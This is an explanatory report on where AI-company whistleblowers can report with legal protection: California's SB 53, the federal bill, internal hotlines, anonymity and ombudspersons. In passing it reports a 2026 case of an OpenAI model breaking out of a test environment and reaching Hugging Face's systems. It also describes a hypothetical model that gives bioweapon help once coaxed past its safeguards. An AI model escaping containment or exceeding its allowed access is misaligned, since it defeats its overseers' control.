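# Reporting channels and recipients for AI whistleblowers

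## Why does it matter where an AI whistleblower reports?

A whistleblower is someone who learns through their work of a danger or a breach of the law and reports it to a person or body that might act on it. In the AI industry, whistleblowers are usually researchers, engineers or contractors at companies that build advanced models. Employers sometimes punish whistleblowers by firing them, denying them promotions or withholding money they have earned. Whistleblower laws forbid this, but only for certain reports, called *protected disclosures*. Whether a report is protected depends on who makes it, what they disclose and, less obviously, who receives it.

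The person or body that receives a whistleblower's report is the *recipient*, and the route the report takes is the *channel*. An internal channel ends inside the company, with a manager, a hotline or the board. An external channel ends at a public authority. Giving the information to the press or the general public is *public disclosure*. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) divides recipients the same way, into the employer, the government and everyone else.

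The United States has no single whistleblower statute for private companies. Railway workers and food-plant workers each have their own federal law, but AI employees do not. They depend mostly on state law, in practice California's.

### One memo, four inboxes

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, describes a hypothetical case in which safety tests show that a model, with a little coaxing past its safeguards, gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway. Suppose one of the testers works in California and writes all this down in a two-page memo.

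The tester could send the memo to California's attorney general. SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026, and FindLaw's text of it names the attorney general as one of a few recipients. The tester must be a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk", which would probably include a bioweapon. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines the term as a foreseeable risk of certain kinds of AI incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

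Now suppose the memo goes to Cal OES, the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 does not list this office as a recipient for employees' warnings of catastrophic risk, even though companies must send their own incident reports there. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the split as "perhaps unusual". The tester would have to rely on California's older general law, Labor Code section 1102.5, which protects reports to any government agency but only if they concern a violation of law. Releasing the model may not have violated any law.

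It is less clear whether SB 53 protects a report to a member of Congress. The law protects reports to "a federal authority" but does not define the phrase, and LawAI thinks it may leave legislators out. A whistleblower who goes to a newspaper is less likely to be protected, because SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.

Trade secret law creates a second risk. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Giving the same document to a reporter can lead to a lawsuit or even a criminal charge. If an AI danger breaks no law, the immunity does not clearly cover even a confidential memo to the attorney general, although SB 53 would still forbid the company to retaliate.

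### Stopping retaliation is not the same as stopping the danger

A whistleblower law can forbid retaliation, name the recipients of reports, and require a recipient to act. People often don't distinguish these functions, but a law that does one well may do nothing about the others.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, is mostly a ban on retaliation, which is a matter between employer and worker. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if 180 days passed without a final decision. A worker who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages. The option of going to court matters because the bill borrows its complaint procedure from aviation law. Wilson and colleagues report that an investigation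 under that law into a complaint by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett took nearly four years. But the Labor Department would decide only whether the company had punished the worker unlawfully, so the worker could win the case while the model stayed on the market.

When a law names the recipients of reports, workers know where they can report with protection. They also know where a report will be useful, if lawmakers choose a body that can handle it. LawAI recommends that any federal bill set up a hotline or a designated office for AI reports. Workers would then have an obvious place to go and some assurance that the right people would read what they sent. Companies would worry less about their secrets, especially if the law protected no other channel. But if only one channel were protected, a worker who met a slow or hostile official would have no other protected place to report.

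American AI law so far does little to make the recipient of a report act. SB 53 requires a large developer (one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) to send an employee who reports internally a monthly update on the investigation, but it doesn't require similar updates from the attorney general. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, that office must produce a yearly report, starting in January 2027, with anonymized and aggregated information about the employee reports it has reviewed. It must also refer calls made to the state's whistleblower hotline to the appropriate authority. The federal bill places no duty on the official who receives a warning.

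### What is particular to AI

Every industry has some version of these problems, but they are worse in AI, partly because the evidence is harder for outsiders to assess. An inspector can see that a pipe is corroded, but the evidence that a model is dangerous may be a set of test transcripts from a system that nobody outside the company has used, and reading them properly takes familiarity with that system.

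The evidence is also secret, sometimes for good reason. LawAI points out that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company acquire a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by hiring one of the rival's employees. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. Wilson and colleagues think companies exaggerate the conflict between secrecy and whistleblowing, because the finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret and they know of few whistleblowers who have revealed trade secrets. Both points seem right and favor recipients who can read confidential material and keep it confidential.

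Most whistleblower statutes assume that the employer has done something illegal, but when Wilson and colleagues wrote in June 2025, no American law specifically governed the development of dangerous AI. OpenAI employees had already faced this problem in July 2024, when they complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator of financial markets. They argued that the company's contracts obstructed reports to the authorities and that breaking public safety commitments misled investors. This route works only against a company that has made such commitments.

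SB 53 has narrowed the gap. A missed incident report or a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk can now break California law, and any employee may report that. But the law still leaves many concerns uncovered. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and warned a government body.

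Few authorities could have done much with the warning. Wilson and colleagues describe a shortage of qualified technical staff in government agencies, and LawAI finds no federal authority with established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk. One employee said in an anonymous survey that telling journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but added, "I would prefer more direct and structured channels if they existed." This is a single hand-picked reply, so it doesn't show how common the view is.

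### The Right to Warn letter

The question of who should receive AI whistleblowers' reports became public on June 4, 2024, when *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo et al., 2024) asked AI companies to let their staff speak. TIME reported that eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two were from Google DeepMind. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, signed by name, as did both people from Google DeepMind. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

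The immediate background was OpenAI's pressure on departing employees to accept lifelong non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity. Kokotajlo had risked nearly $2 million by refusing. After the terms became public, OpenAI apologized and promised to drop them. The signatories also objected to broad confidentiality agreements, which they wrote left them free to raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

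They made four requests:

1. Companies should neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and should not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. Companies should provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can reach the board, regulators and an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. Companies should support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the same three recipients or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
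4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The process in the second request is the most original part. It would send a report to people who can give the company orders, people who can enforce the law and people who can understand the evidence, presumably because the signatories did not expect any one recipient to be able to do all three. They did not say which independent organization they meant. In the fourth request, the signatories accept that staff should use an adequate process first once one exists, but claim the freedom to go to the public until then.

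These were all requests to companies, which can withdraw their promises. Lawmakers soon took them up. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened an analysis of SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill, by quoting the letter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and convened a working group on frontier AI, according to the committee's 2025 analysis of the successor bill, *SB 53*. Senator Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive in 2024 about the company's restrictive agreements, according to his office, and the federal bill followed in 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal process and protects reports to the attorney general, as the signatories wanted, but it does not include the independent organization.

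### Who may receive a report under four laws

The table compares the two California provisions with the federal bill and the EU Whistleblower Directive, the 2019 law that sets common rules for reporting channels across the European Union.

| Law | Recipients inside the company | Recipients outside it | What the report may concern | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | A person with authority over the employee; another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem | Any government or law enforcement agency; a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry | Violations of law | In force |
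| SB 53 (Labor Code 1107.1) | A person with authority over the covered employee; another *covered* employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem | California's attorney general; a federal authority | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's own rules | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A supervisor; anyone at the employer whom the worker reasonably believes can investigate or address the problem | The appropriate regulatory official; the US attorney general; a regulatory or law enforcement agency; any member or committee of Congress | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | A bill, not law |
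| EU Whistleblower Directive | The employer's internal channel | Authorities that each member state designates; EU bodies with their own channels; the public, under conditions | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | In force; the deadline for national laws was December 2021 |

California's Section 1102.5 protects reports to more agencies than the state's SB 53 does, but on fewer subjects. An employee who is unsure whether the company has broken the law, as most must be, therefore has to rely on SB 53 and its shorter list of agencies. SB 53 also covers fewer recipients inside the company. Read literally, it does not protect an employee who reports a lawful but catastrophic danger to an in-house investigator who is neither the employee's superior nor a covered employee.

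Only the federal bill names Congress. None of the three American texts names a body that tests AI models, although the term "federal authority" in SB 53 might be broad enough to include one.

The federal bill's prospects are uncertain. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered its best chance of a vote. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that whistleblower protections deserve attention, but did not include them in their minimum demands. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the bill does not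 pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

SB 53 is law, but Congress could override it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws. Neither has passed.

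### Five criteria for judging a recipient

Being on the list makes a recipient lawful to approach, but not necessarily a good choice. Five criteria help to judge a recipient: independence from the company, technical skill, power to act, confidentiality and speed. A recipient rarely meets all five. The head of a company's safety team may understand a test result within the hour, but the company pays that person's salary. A state attorney general doesn't work for the company, but may have no staff who can understand the transcripts.

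Independence means that the recipient loses nothing if the report is true. LawAI says an internal channel would fail, for example, if it were run by the in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or overseen by an executive who might be the subject of the report.

The recipient of a report needs technical skill to tell a serious finding from a misreading and to know what further evidence to ask for. LawAI says both Cal OES and the attorney general need access to specialized expertise before they can do this for AI.

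Recipients' power to act on a report varies more than their official titles suggest. Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in where nobody has broken the law. A company's board can halt a release the same day without any statute, which is a good reason to keep internal channels even though they are not independent.

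Confidentiality has to cover both the whistleblower and the material they disclose. California requires a large developer's internal process to allow anonymous reports, but LawAI finds no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality in the channel to the attorney general. Even inside the company, anonymity is fragile, because the employer can often guess who reported something that only a few people could have known.

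How quickly the recipient responds matters because a company may be days away from releasing the model that prompted the report. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, and 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It sets no deadline for the attorney general to respond to an employee who reports the same incident.

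## How does an anonymous reporting system inside an AI company work?

An anonymous reporting system lets an employee send a warning to the company without giving their name. It usually has a web form or phone line, a mailbox for replies, and someone in the company who reads the reports. Companies in many industries run these systems, mostly to catch fraud and harassment.

SB 53 now requires every "large frontier developer" to have an anonymous system for reporting catastrophic AI risk. The term covers companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both tests, though others may well meet them.

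### One report under SB 53

Suppose the tester who wrote the bioweapon memo decides to warn the company first, which SB 53 allows but does not require. The tester should already know the channel exists. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires a frontier developer to tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or through a yearly written notice that each employee acknowledges.

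Only covered employees are entitled to use the channel. Contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, are not. A company may still open it to everyone, and LawAI thinks other employees who use it to report a violation of law would most likely be protected by California's older general statute.

The tester needs only a good-faith belief, not proof, that the information in the memo indicates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. The tester does not have to give a name. The company decides how the report is routed. Its process must be "reasonable", but lawmakers did not define the word or set rules for keeping the tester's name secret if the company learns it.

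SB 53 requires monthly updates on the state of the investigation and what the company has done in response. A plain suggestion box is not enough, because the company must be able to reach the person who made the report. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, and the tester has no right of appeal if the company decides that nothing is wrong.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. LawAI considers this one of the channel's most important features, because directors learn what worries employees and can see how the channel's managers have handled it. But if a release is days away, a company that does only the minimum could release the model before any director reads a report about it. Sharing a report also increases the number of people who might recognize its author.

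If the tester accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company's duty to share does not apply to that person, but nothing in the exception forbids the company from briefing them anyway. The exception also covers only the quarterly briefing, so the accused could still run the channel or supervise the investigation. If the accused is the chief executive, most of the other officers who receive the report work for that person.

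A company that neglects its internal channel risks only small fines. The duty to run one is in the Labor Code, and LawAI puts the maximum fine there at $10,000 per violation. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million apply to failures such as not reporting an incident or breaching the company's own published safety framework. A company that had written the channel into that framework might face the larger penalty.

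### Writing back to someone without a name

An anonymous reporting system usually works as a two-way mailbox. The employee opens a web page, writes the report, attaches any documents and receives login details that are not tied to a name. The company reads the report and leaves questions through its own account on the same system, so neither side needs the other's email address. The employee logs in later and decides whether to answer.

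Follow-up messages matter because a first report often gives investigators too little to act on. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that the company may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. Its hotline, the Integrity Line, takes spoken and written reports. OpenAI can use the hotline to ask for more information or propose a meeting, and the reporter can refuse.

Many companies pay an outside firm to run the mailbox. Anthropic uses NAVEX, a large vendor of these systems, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. An outside operator can keep connection records, such as the internet address a report came from, on computers that the company does not control, which helps prevent the company's IT staff from identifying the reporter. But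 the operator normally passes the text of the report to the company, which is also its customer, so using an outside operator does not help if the recipient there would rather do nothing.

OpenAI writes that it has "no way to access the metadata" that would identify an anonymous reporter. That may well be true, but employees can't check it. The Right to Warn letter asked for a higher standard, a "verifiably anonymous" process. An outside audit of the system, with published results, would come closer to meeting that standard.

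### How anonymity fails

Even if the software works perfectly, the contents of a report can identify its author. Suppose six people ran the biology tests, and two of them objected to the release in a meeting. The company's access logs show who opened the transcripts in the week before the report arrived, and the report cites a number from a draft that went to three people. Together, these facts may leave only one plausible author, even if the company never accesses the mailbox.

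Writing style can also help identify the employee, since the employer has years of their messages to compare with the report, and an AI company is well equipped to do this. The employee could ask a chatbot to rewrite the report, but the company's own chatbot may log the request. A work laptop may record the visit to the reporting page. Two-way mailboxes add another risk, because each answer to an investigator's question can narrow the list of suspects.

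LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who made a report, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, because few people could then have written it. Opening the channel to all staff therefore protects the safety team as well as everyone else.

SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report. An employee could argue that a process is not really anonymous if the company tries to identify the people who use it, or that doing so is itself retaliation, but would have to rely on the law's general wording. OpenAI's policy is more specific in its European appendix, where the company promises not to reveal a reporter's identity, or details from which someone could deduce it, beyond authorized staff without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns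 Policy* (2026) points out that employees elsewhere get no such written promise.

Anonymity can also make a later lawsuit harder. Under SB 53, an employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. If the employee shows this, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. An anonymous reporter would probably first have to show that the company suspected who wrote the report, since it could hardly punish someone for it otherwise. This is one reason to consult an independent lawyer before sending anything, as AIWI advises for high-stakes concerns.

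### Good faith is not enough for protection

SB 53 lets an employee use the internal channel in good faith, but it protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation is real. LawAI calls these standards inconsistent. Good faith requires honesty, while reasonable cause also depends on whether the evidence would persuade a sensible person in the employee's position.

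Suppose the tester's memo describes a model explaining a dangerous laboratory procedure. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. If the procedure is in a standard textbook, and the tester should have known this, the tester's belief may have been honest but not reasonable. If the company then identified and demoted the tester, the tester might have no claim under SB 53, despite having used the channel as lawmakers intended.

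The gap probably affects few cases. Reasonable cause does not require the employee to be right, and LawAI notes that lawyers generally consider the standard friendly to whistleblowers. The gap may do more harm by deterring people from reporting at all, because they cannot know in advance what a judge would find reasonable. An internal channel is most useful for early and uncertain concerns, which are also the ones most likely to fall short of the standard. Lawmakers could close the gap by protecting every good-faith report made through the channel.

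SB 53 may have a second gap, because its short list of internal recipients may not include a compliance officer who reads hotline messages. That officer may be neither the tester's superior nor a covered employee. A court might well reject such a literal reading, since it would mean that lawmakers required a channel and then left its users unprotected.

OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that an AI safety concern needs more attention. This is much easier to meet than SB 53's test, because the employee doesn't have to foresee a catastrophe. But the definition is company policy rather than law, and AIWI warns that internal policies usually create no enforceable rights in the United States, where most employment contracts let the employer dismiss people at will.

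### Who should run the channel?

SB 53 lets the company decide who reads the reports, and this choice probably matters more than the software. In-house lawyers know how to preserve evidence and recognize a violation, but their duty is to the company. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, which tells insiders to be especially wary of channels run by a company's legal department. It notes that company lawyers have no obligation to pass complaints to the government. The company might also claim attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with its lawyers out of court. An employee who later sued for retaliation might be unable to see how the company handled the report.

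A safety team can understand the evidence quickly, but the report may be about that team's own work. According to AIWI, Anthropic sends reports about breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, to the executive who oversees that policy. Reports about that executive go to the company's president. This prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but both recipients are senior managers.

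A board committee is further from the people who might be at fault and can overrule them. But directors meet only occasionally and may not be able to understand a test transcript. A sensible compromise would be for a compliance team to receive reports and consult technical staff under strict confidentiality. Serious reports would go straight to a board committee instead of waiting for the quarterly briefing. Some organizations outside AI also use an ombudsperson, who advises people before they make a formal report.

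OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say that the people who handle reports can investigate even senior managers and hire outside experts without asking permission. This was the most independent option the companies could choose in their answers, which appear in *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The option describes how an investigation starts. After finishing a misconduct case, an investigator under OpenAI's 2026 policy takes the findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment" on the outcome.

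### What the companies have published

OpenAI set up the Integrity Line in April 2024, according to the web page that accompanies its *Raising Concerns Policy*. Two months later, the Right to Warn signatories asked for a hotline that also reached regulators and independent experts. OpenAI was the first leading AI company to publish its policy, in October 2024, and expanded it from 3 pages to 13 in January 2026.

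The new policy covers everyone who works for OpenAI, including contractors, and treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. For misconduct, which includes breaches of law, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. The bioweapon memo would probably count as an AI safety concern. The Compliance team would discuss it with experts and might pass it to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or a board committee. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation and sets no timetable for it. It promises only to tell the reporter when the review is over.

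AIWI found no explicit commitment in OpenAI's policy to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly briefings, or to a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these things without having written them down. AIWI still judged the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's, and found that it significantly or partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made on the earlier version.

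In December 2025, Anthropic became the second AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy, but the policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its separate policies on other kinds of misconduct were still private when AIWI reviewed the published one. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions.

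The table shows what each company had made public by early 2026. For private policies, it relies on the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | What is public | What the channel covers | Anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Misconduct; AI safety concerns, lawful or not | Two-way anonymous line |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Those breaches; private policies cover other matters | Anonymous reports through NAVEX |
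| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | Violations of law and of its safety framework; other credible safety concerns | Anonymous reports with technical safeguards |
| Meta | Code of conduct that refers to a policy; a hotline | Policy not public | Policy not public |
| xAI | No policy | Violations of law only | Anonymous reports, but no specified safeguards |

Google DeepMind reported the most demanding timetable, with an acknowledgment within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. It also said that the staff who handle reports include AI experts. Outsiders cannot check either claim because the detailed policies are internal.

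xAI's answers were the weakest of the four. It had no timetable and no detailed provisions against retaliation. A channel that took only reports of lawbreaking would not satisfy SB 53 if xAI counted as a large frontier developer, because the law also requires a channel for lawful but catastrophic dangers. The survey took place before SB 53 came into force, however, and xAI may have changed its policy since.

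A good policy may not be enough to make employees trust a hotline, because they are likely to care more about how the company has treated past critics. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but finds that the company has undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

### What insiders know about their channels

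AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 to make six AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies. The appeal, signed by more than 35 people and organizations, also asks for evidence of how their reporting systems perform, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and what happened to the people who made them. The Information reported that one of the companies, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

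AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies for the campaign. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share did not know about their companies' internal reporting systems or did not understand them. One person wrote in an anonymous survey that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences", rather than dismissal, for using official channels. At least one former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took the training on internal reporting. If so, an employee could attract suspicion before reporting anything.

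This evidence is thin because AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how many distrusted their channel, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may be unusually worried. AIWI designed a larger survey with Coventry University to improve on this evidence. It invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions about barriers to speaking up, and has promised a report.

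The survey has the same difficulty as a hotline. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection", but also says it detects impostors by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. Protecting anonymity and detecting impostors are both reasonable aims, but they conflict, so anyone who runs an anonymous channel has to decide how much to learn about the people using it.

### Do internal hotlines prevent harm?

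The best evidence comes from ordinary corporate hotlines. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies, using data from NAVEX, the vendor that Anthropic uses. They examined how many reports each company received, how much information the reports contained, how thoroughly managers reviewed them and how the reviews ended. They also compared companies whose employees actively used the system with those whose employees did not.

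Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts were lower. In an earlier summary, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), they conclude that a high number of reports reflects managers' efforts to deal with problems early and does not necessarily mean the company has more problems.

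The first half of that conclusion is well supported. Some executives aim for zero reports, according to an article on the study that NAVEX Global (2018) republished. A company can easily achieve this by never telling employees about the hotline. A director of an AI company who hears that nobody has reported anything should therefore ask whether employees know how to make a report.

The second half is harder to establish because companies did not receive active hotlines at random. Honest, competent managers might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, so the hotline could be a sign of good management rather than the cause of the better results. Companies with active systems were also typically older and more profitable, according to the same article. Researchers can adjust for age and profit much more easily than for honesty. Pelletier (2019), in *Whistleblower Hotlines*, describes the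 finding as a correlation, which cannot establish the "clear return on investment" promised in the headline.

Fines and lawsuits depend on what outsiders discover as well as on what companies do wrong. A hotline might reduce them because managers fix problems, which benefits both the company and the public, or because employees who complain internally never tell a regulator, which benefits only the company if the problem remains.

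The study also compares busy hotlines with quiet ones, all from a single vendor, so it cannot show what happens when a company introduces its first hotline. Most importantly, typical corporate reports concern matters such as theft, harassment and accounting, where a wronged party can sue and a regulator can impose a fine. A dangerous but lawful AI model might lead to neither until it had caused a disaster.

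A similar study of AI companies would need data they do not publish. AIWI reports that a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, while AIWI itself found no leading AI company that did so. Anthropic has come closest, by informally sharing some information about the use of its channel during a review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its published policy also commits it to monitoring and reviewing compliance.

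## Can an ombudsperson or speak-up guardian make it safer to raise a concern?

An ombudsperson is someone an organization appoints to hear concerns in confidence, explain people's options and help settle problems informally. Universities, hospitals and companies employ them, and members of the profession often call themselves "ombuds". An employee who isn't ready to use a hotline can talk a concern over with an ombudsperson first. England's health service has speak-up guardians, who similarly help colleagues raise concerns and get an answer.

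The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) urges every state to adopt a model law on ombudspersons. It rests on four principles:

1. Independence: the ombudsperson reports to leaders senior enough to shield the office from pressure, and holds no other job that would compromise the role.
2. Impartiality: the ombudsperson takes no side, not even that of the person who came for help.
3. Informality: the ombudsperson cannot make company decisions, discipline anyone or conduct a formal investigation.
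4. Confidentiality: the ombudsperson does not reveal who visited or what they said, with a few exceptions.

A hotline, by contrast, passes a report to the company, which must then decide how to respond. A compliance officer investigates on the company's behalf, and the American Bar Association considers that job incompatible with an ombudsperson's. The older kind of ombudsman, whose powers come from a statute, can investigate complaints from the public against government departments.

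The title "ombudsperson" does not reliably indicate what the person does. Anyone may use it without a certificate, and some offices with similar names, such as the congressional Whistleblower Ombuds, do a different job. Employees should read the office's charter, which sets out what the organization's ombudsperson may do.

### What happens during a visit

Suppose the tester who wrote the bioweapon memo works for an AI company whose ombudsperson follows the model law. A good ombudsperson begins by explaining what they will keep confidential and what they might not. The tester then describes the test results and asks what to do. The ombudsperson cannot give legal advice, but can go through the options, which include speaking to a manager, using the anonymous channel, writing to the attorney general and hiring a lawyer.

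The ombudsperson may take notes but must store them where the company cannot read them and destroy them promptly. If somebody asks whether the tester came in, the ombudsperson will usually neither confirm nor deny it.

With the tester's permission, the ombudsperson could ask the head of safety whether anyone senior has reviewed the biology results, though the model law also lets the ombudsperson decline. Without permission, they can act only in ways that protect the tester's identity. They might tell the chief executive that some employees are worried about how the company approves releases, but they would probably have to leave out the biology results because so few people ran those tests.

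The model law lets an ombudsperson break confidentiality if there appears to be "an imminent risk of serious harm". In most workplaces this would be rare, such as a threat of violence, but in an AI company the planned release of an AI model that can help someone make a biological weapon might qualify. The ombudsperson, not the tester, decides whether the exception applies, and the model law does not specify whom the ombudsperson should tell. A tester who wants to control who learns about the results should ask about this exception before describing them.

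The other, narrower exceptions allow an ombudsperson to disclose information when a law expressly requires it or when answering a formal accusation of professional misconduct.

### Why telling an ombudsperson is not the same as reporting

Under the model law, telling the ombudsperson something does not put the company on notice, meaning the company has not legally received a complaint. This rule makes confidentiality possible, since an ombudsperson who received complaints for the company would have to pass them on. But if an AI model later causes harm, the rule also lets the company say nobody warned it. Ombuds Blog (2026) reports that the profession's draft revised standards clarify the same rule. The draft would also stop an organization from claiming to follow the standards while leaving out the parts it dislikes.

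Talking to an ombudsperson is probably not a protected disclosure either. An ombudsperson would not usually be among SB 53's internal recipients, because they have no authority over the employee or power to correct the problem. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a little more promising because it covers reports to a colleague who the whistleblower believes has authority to "investigate, discover, or terminate the misconduct" (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026). The tester could argue that an ombudsperson can discover misconduct by asking questions around the company, but the ban on formal investigations would weaken that argument.

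Ombudspersons need protection too. Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill does not explicitly protect someone who helps another person make a disclosure. If the company fired the ombudsperson for helping the tester write to a regulator, the ombudsperson might have no claim under the bill unless the help was part of an investigation or legal action. Lawmakers could fix both problems by protecting the conversation and the help without treating either as notice to the company.

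The law on keeping these conversations out of court is also weak. If the tester sued for retaliation, either side might demand the ombudsperson's notes or testimony. Attorney-client privilege is well established, but an ombudsperson usually has to persuade a judge to recognize a similar privilege in the particular case. The judge may apply a four-part test:

1. The people talking believed that nobody would disclose what they said.
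2. Their relationship depends on confidentiality.
3. Society considers the relationship worth encouraging.
4. Disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help the court reach the right result.

The American Bar Association acknowledges that this argument can be hard to win. Some states have no equivalent of the federal rule that lets judges recognize such privileges. A court might also decide that the ombudsperson, often a senior employee, is an agent of the company, and order the same disclosure as from anyone else there. The International Ombuds Association, the main professional body, advises organizations on how to resist such demands. If the company doesn't know that the person suing visited the ombudsperson, the association recommends that the company's lawyers object in general terms to releasing confidential material, without mentioning the office.

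Stronger privilege would not always help the whistleblower. In courts that recognize it, the privilege belongs to the ombudsperson, and the visitor cannot waive it. A tester who lost their job after raising a danger with the ombudsperson could not make the ombudsperson confirm that they had raised it. For legal protection, the tester therefore needs to report separately, preferably in writing, to a recipient that the law names.

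The model law would make these conversations confidential by statute, but only in states that adopt it. The International Ombuds Association says that after the Bar Association's unanimous vote in February 2026, the two associations set up a joint taskforce to plan how to lobby the states.

### England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

The Bar Association's report on the model law argues that ombudspersons build trust and reveal problems early, but gives no outcome data. Such data would be hard to collect, partly because ombudspersons destroy their records. The evidence on England's speak-up guardians is better because they count their cases and researchers have studied their work.

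The guardян role followed a 2015 review by Sir Robert Francis, *Freedom to Speak Up*, which gathered testimony from health workers who had suffered reprisals. NIHR's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardians need more support, study finds* reports that all NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England, introduced guardians from October 2016. A nurse worried about unsafe staffing would normally tell a manager first. If that fails or feels too risky, the nurse can go to the guardian, who takes the concern to someone able to deal with it, presses for a timely response and makes sure the nurse hears back.

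The number of guardians grew from about 200 in 2017 to 1,519 by March 2026, when they worked with 820 organizations, including hospices and private providers. The National Guardian's Office gives the number of cases they handled in its *Annual Report April 2025* (2026).

| Year, from April to March | Cases brought to guardians |
|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 |
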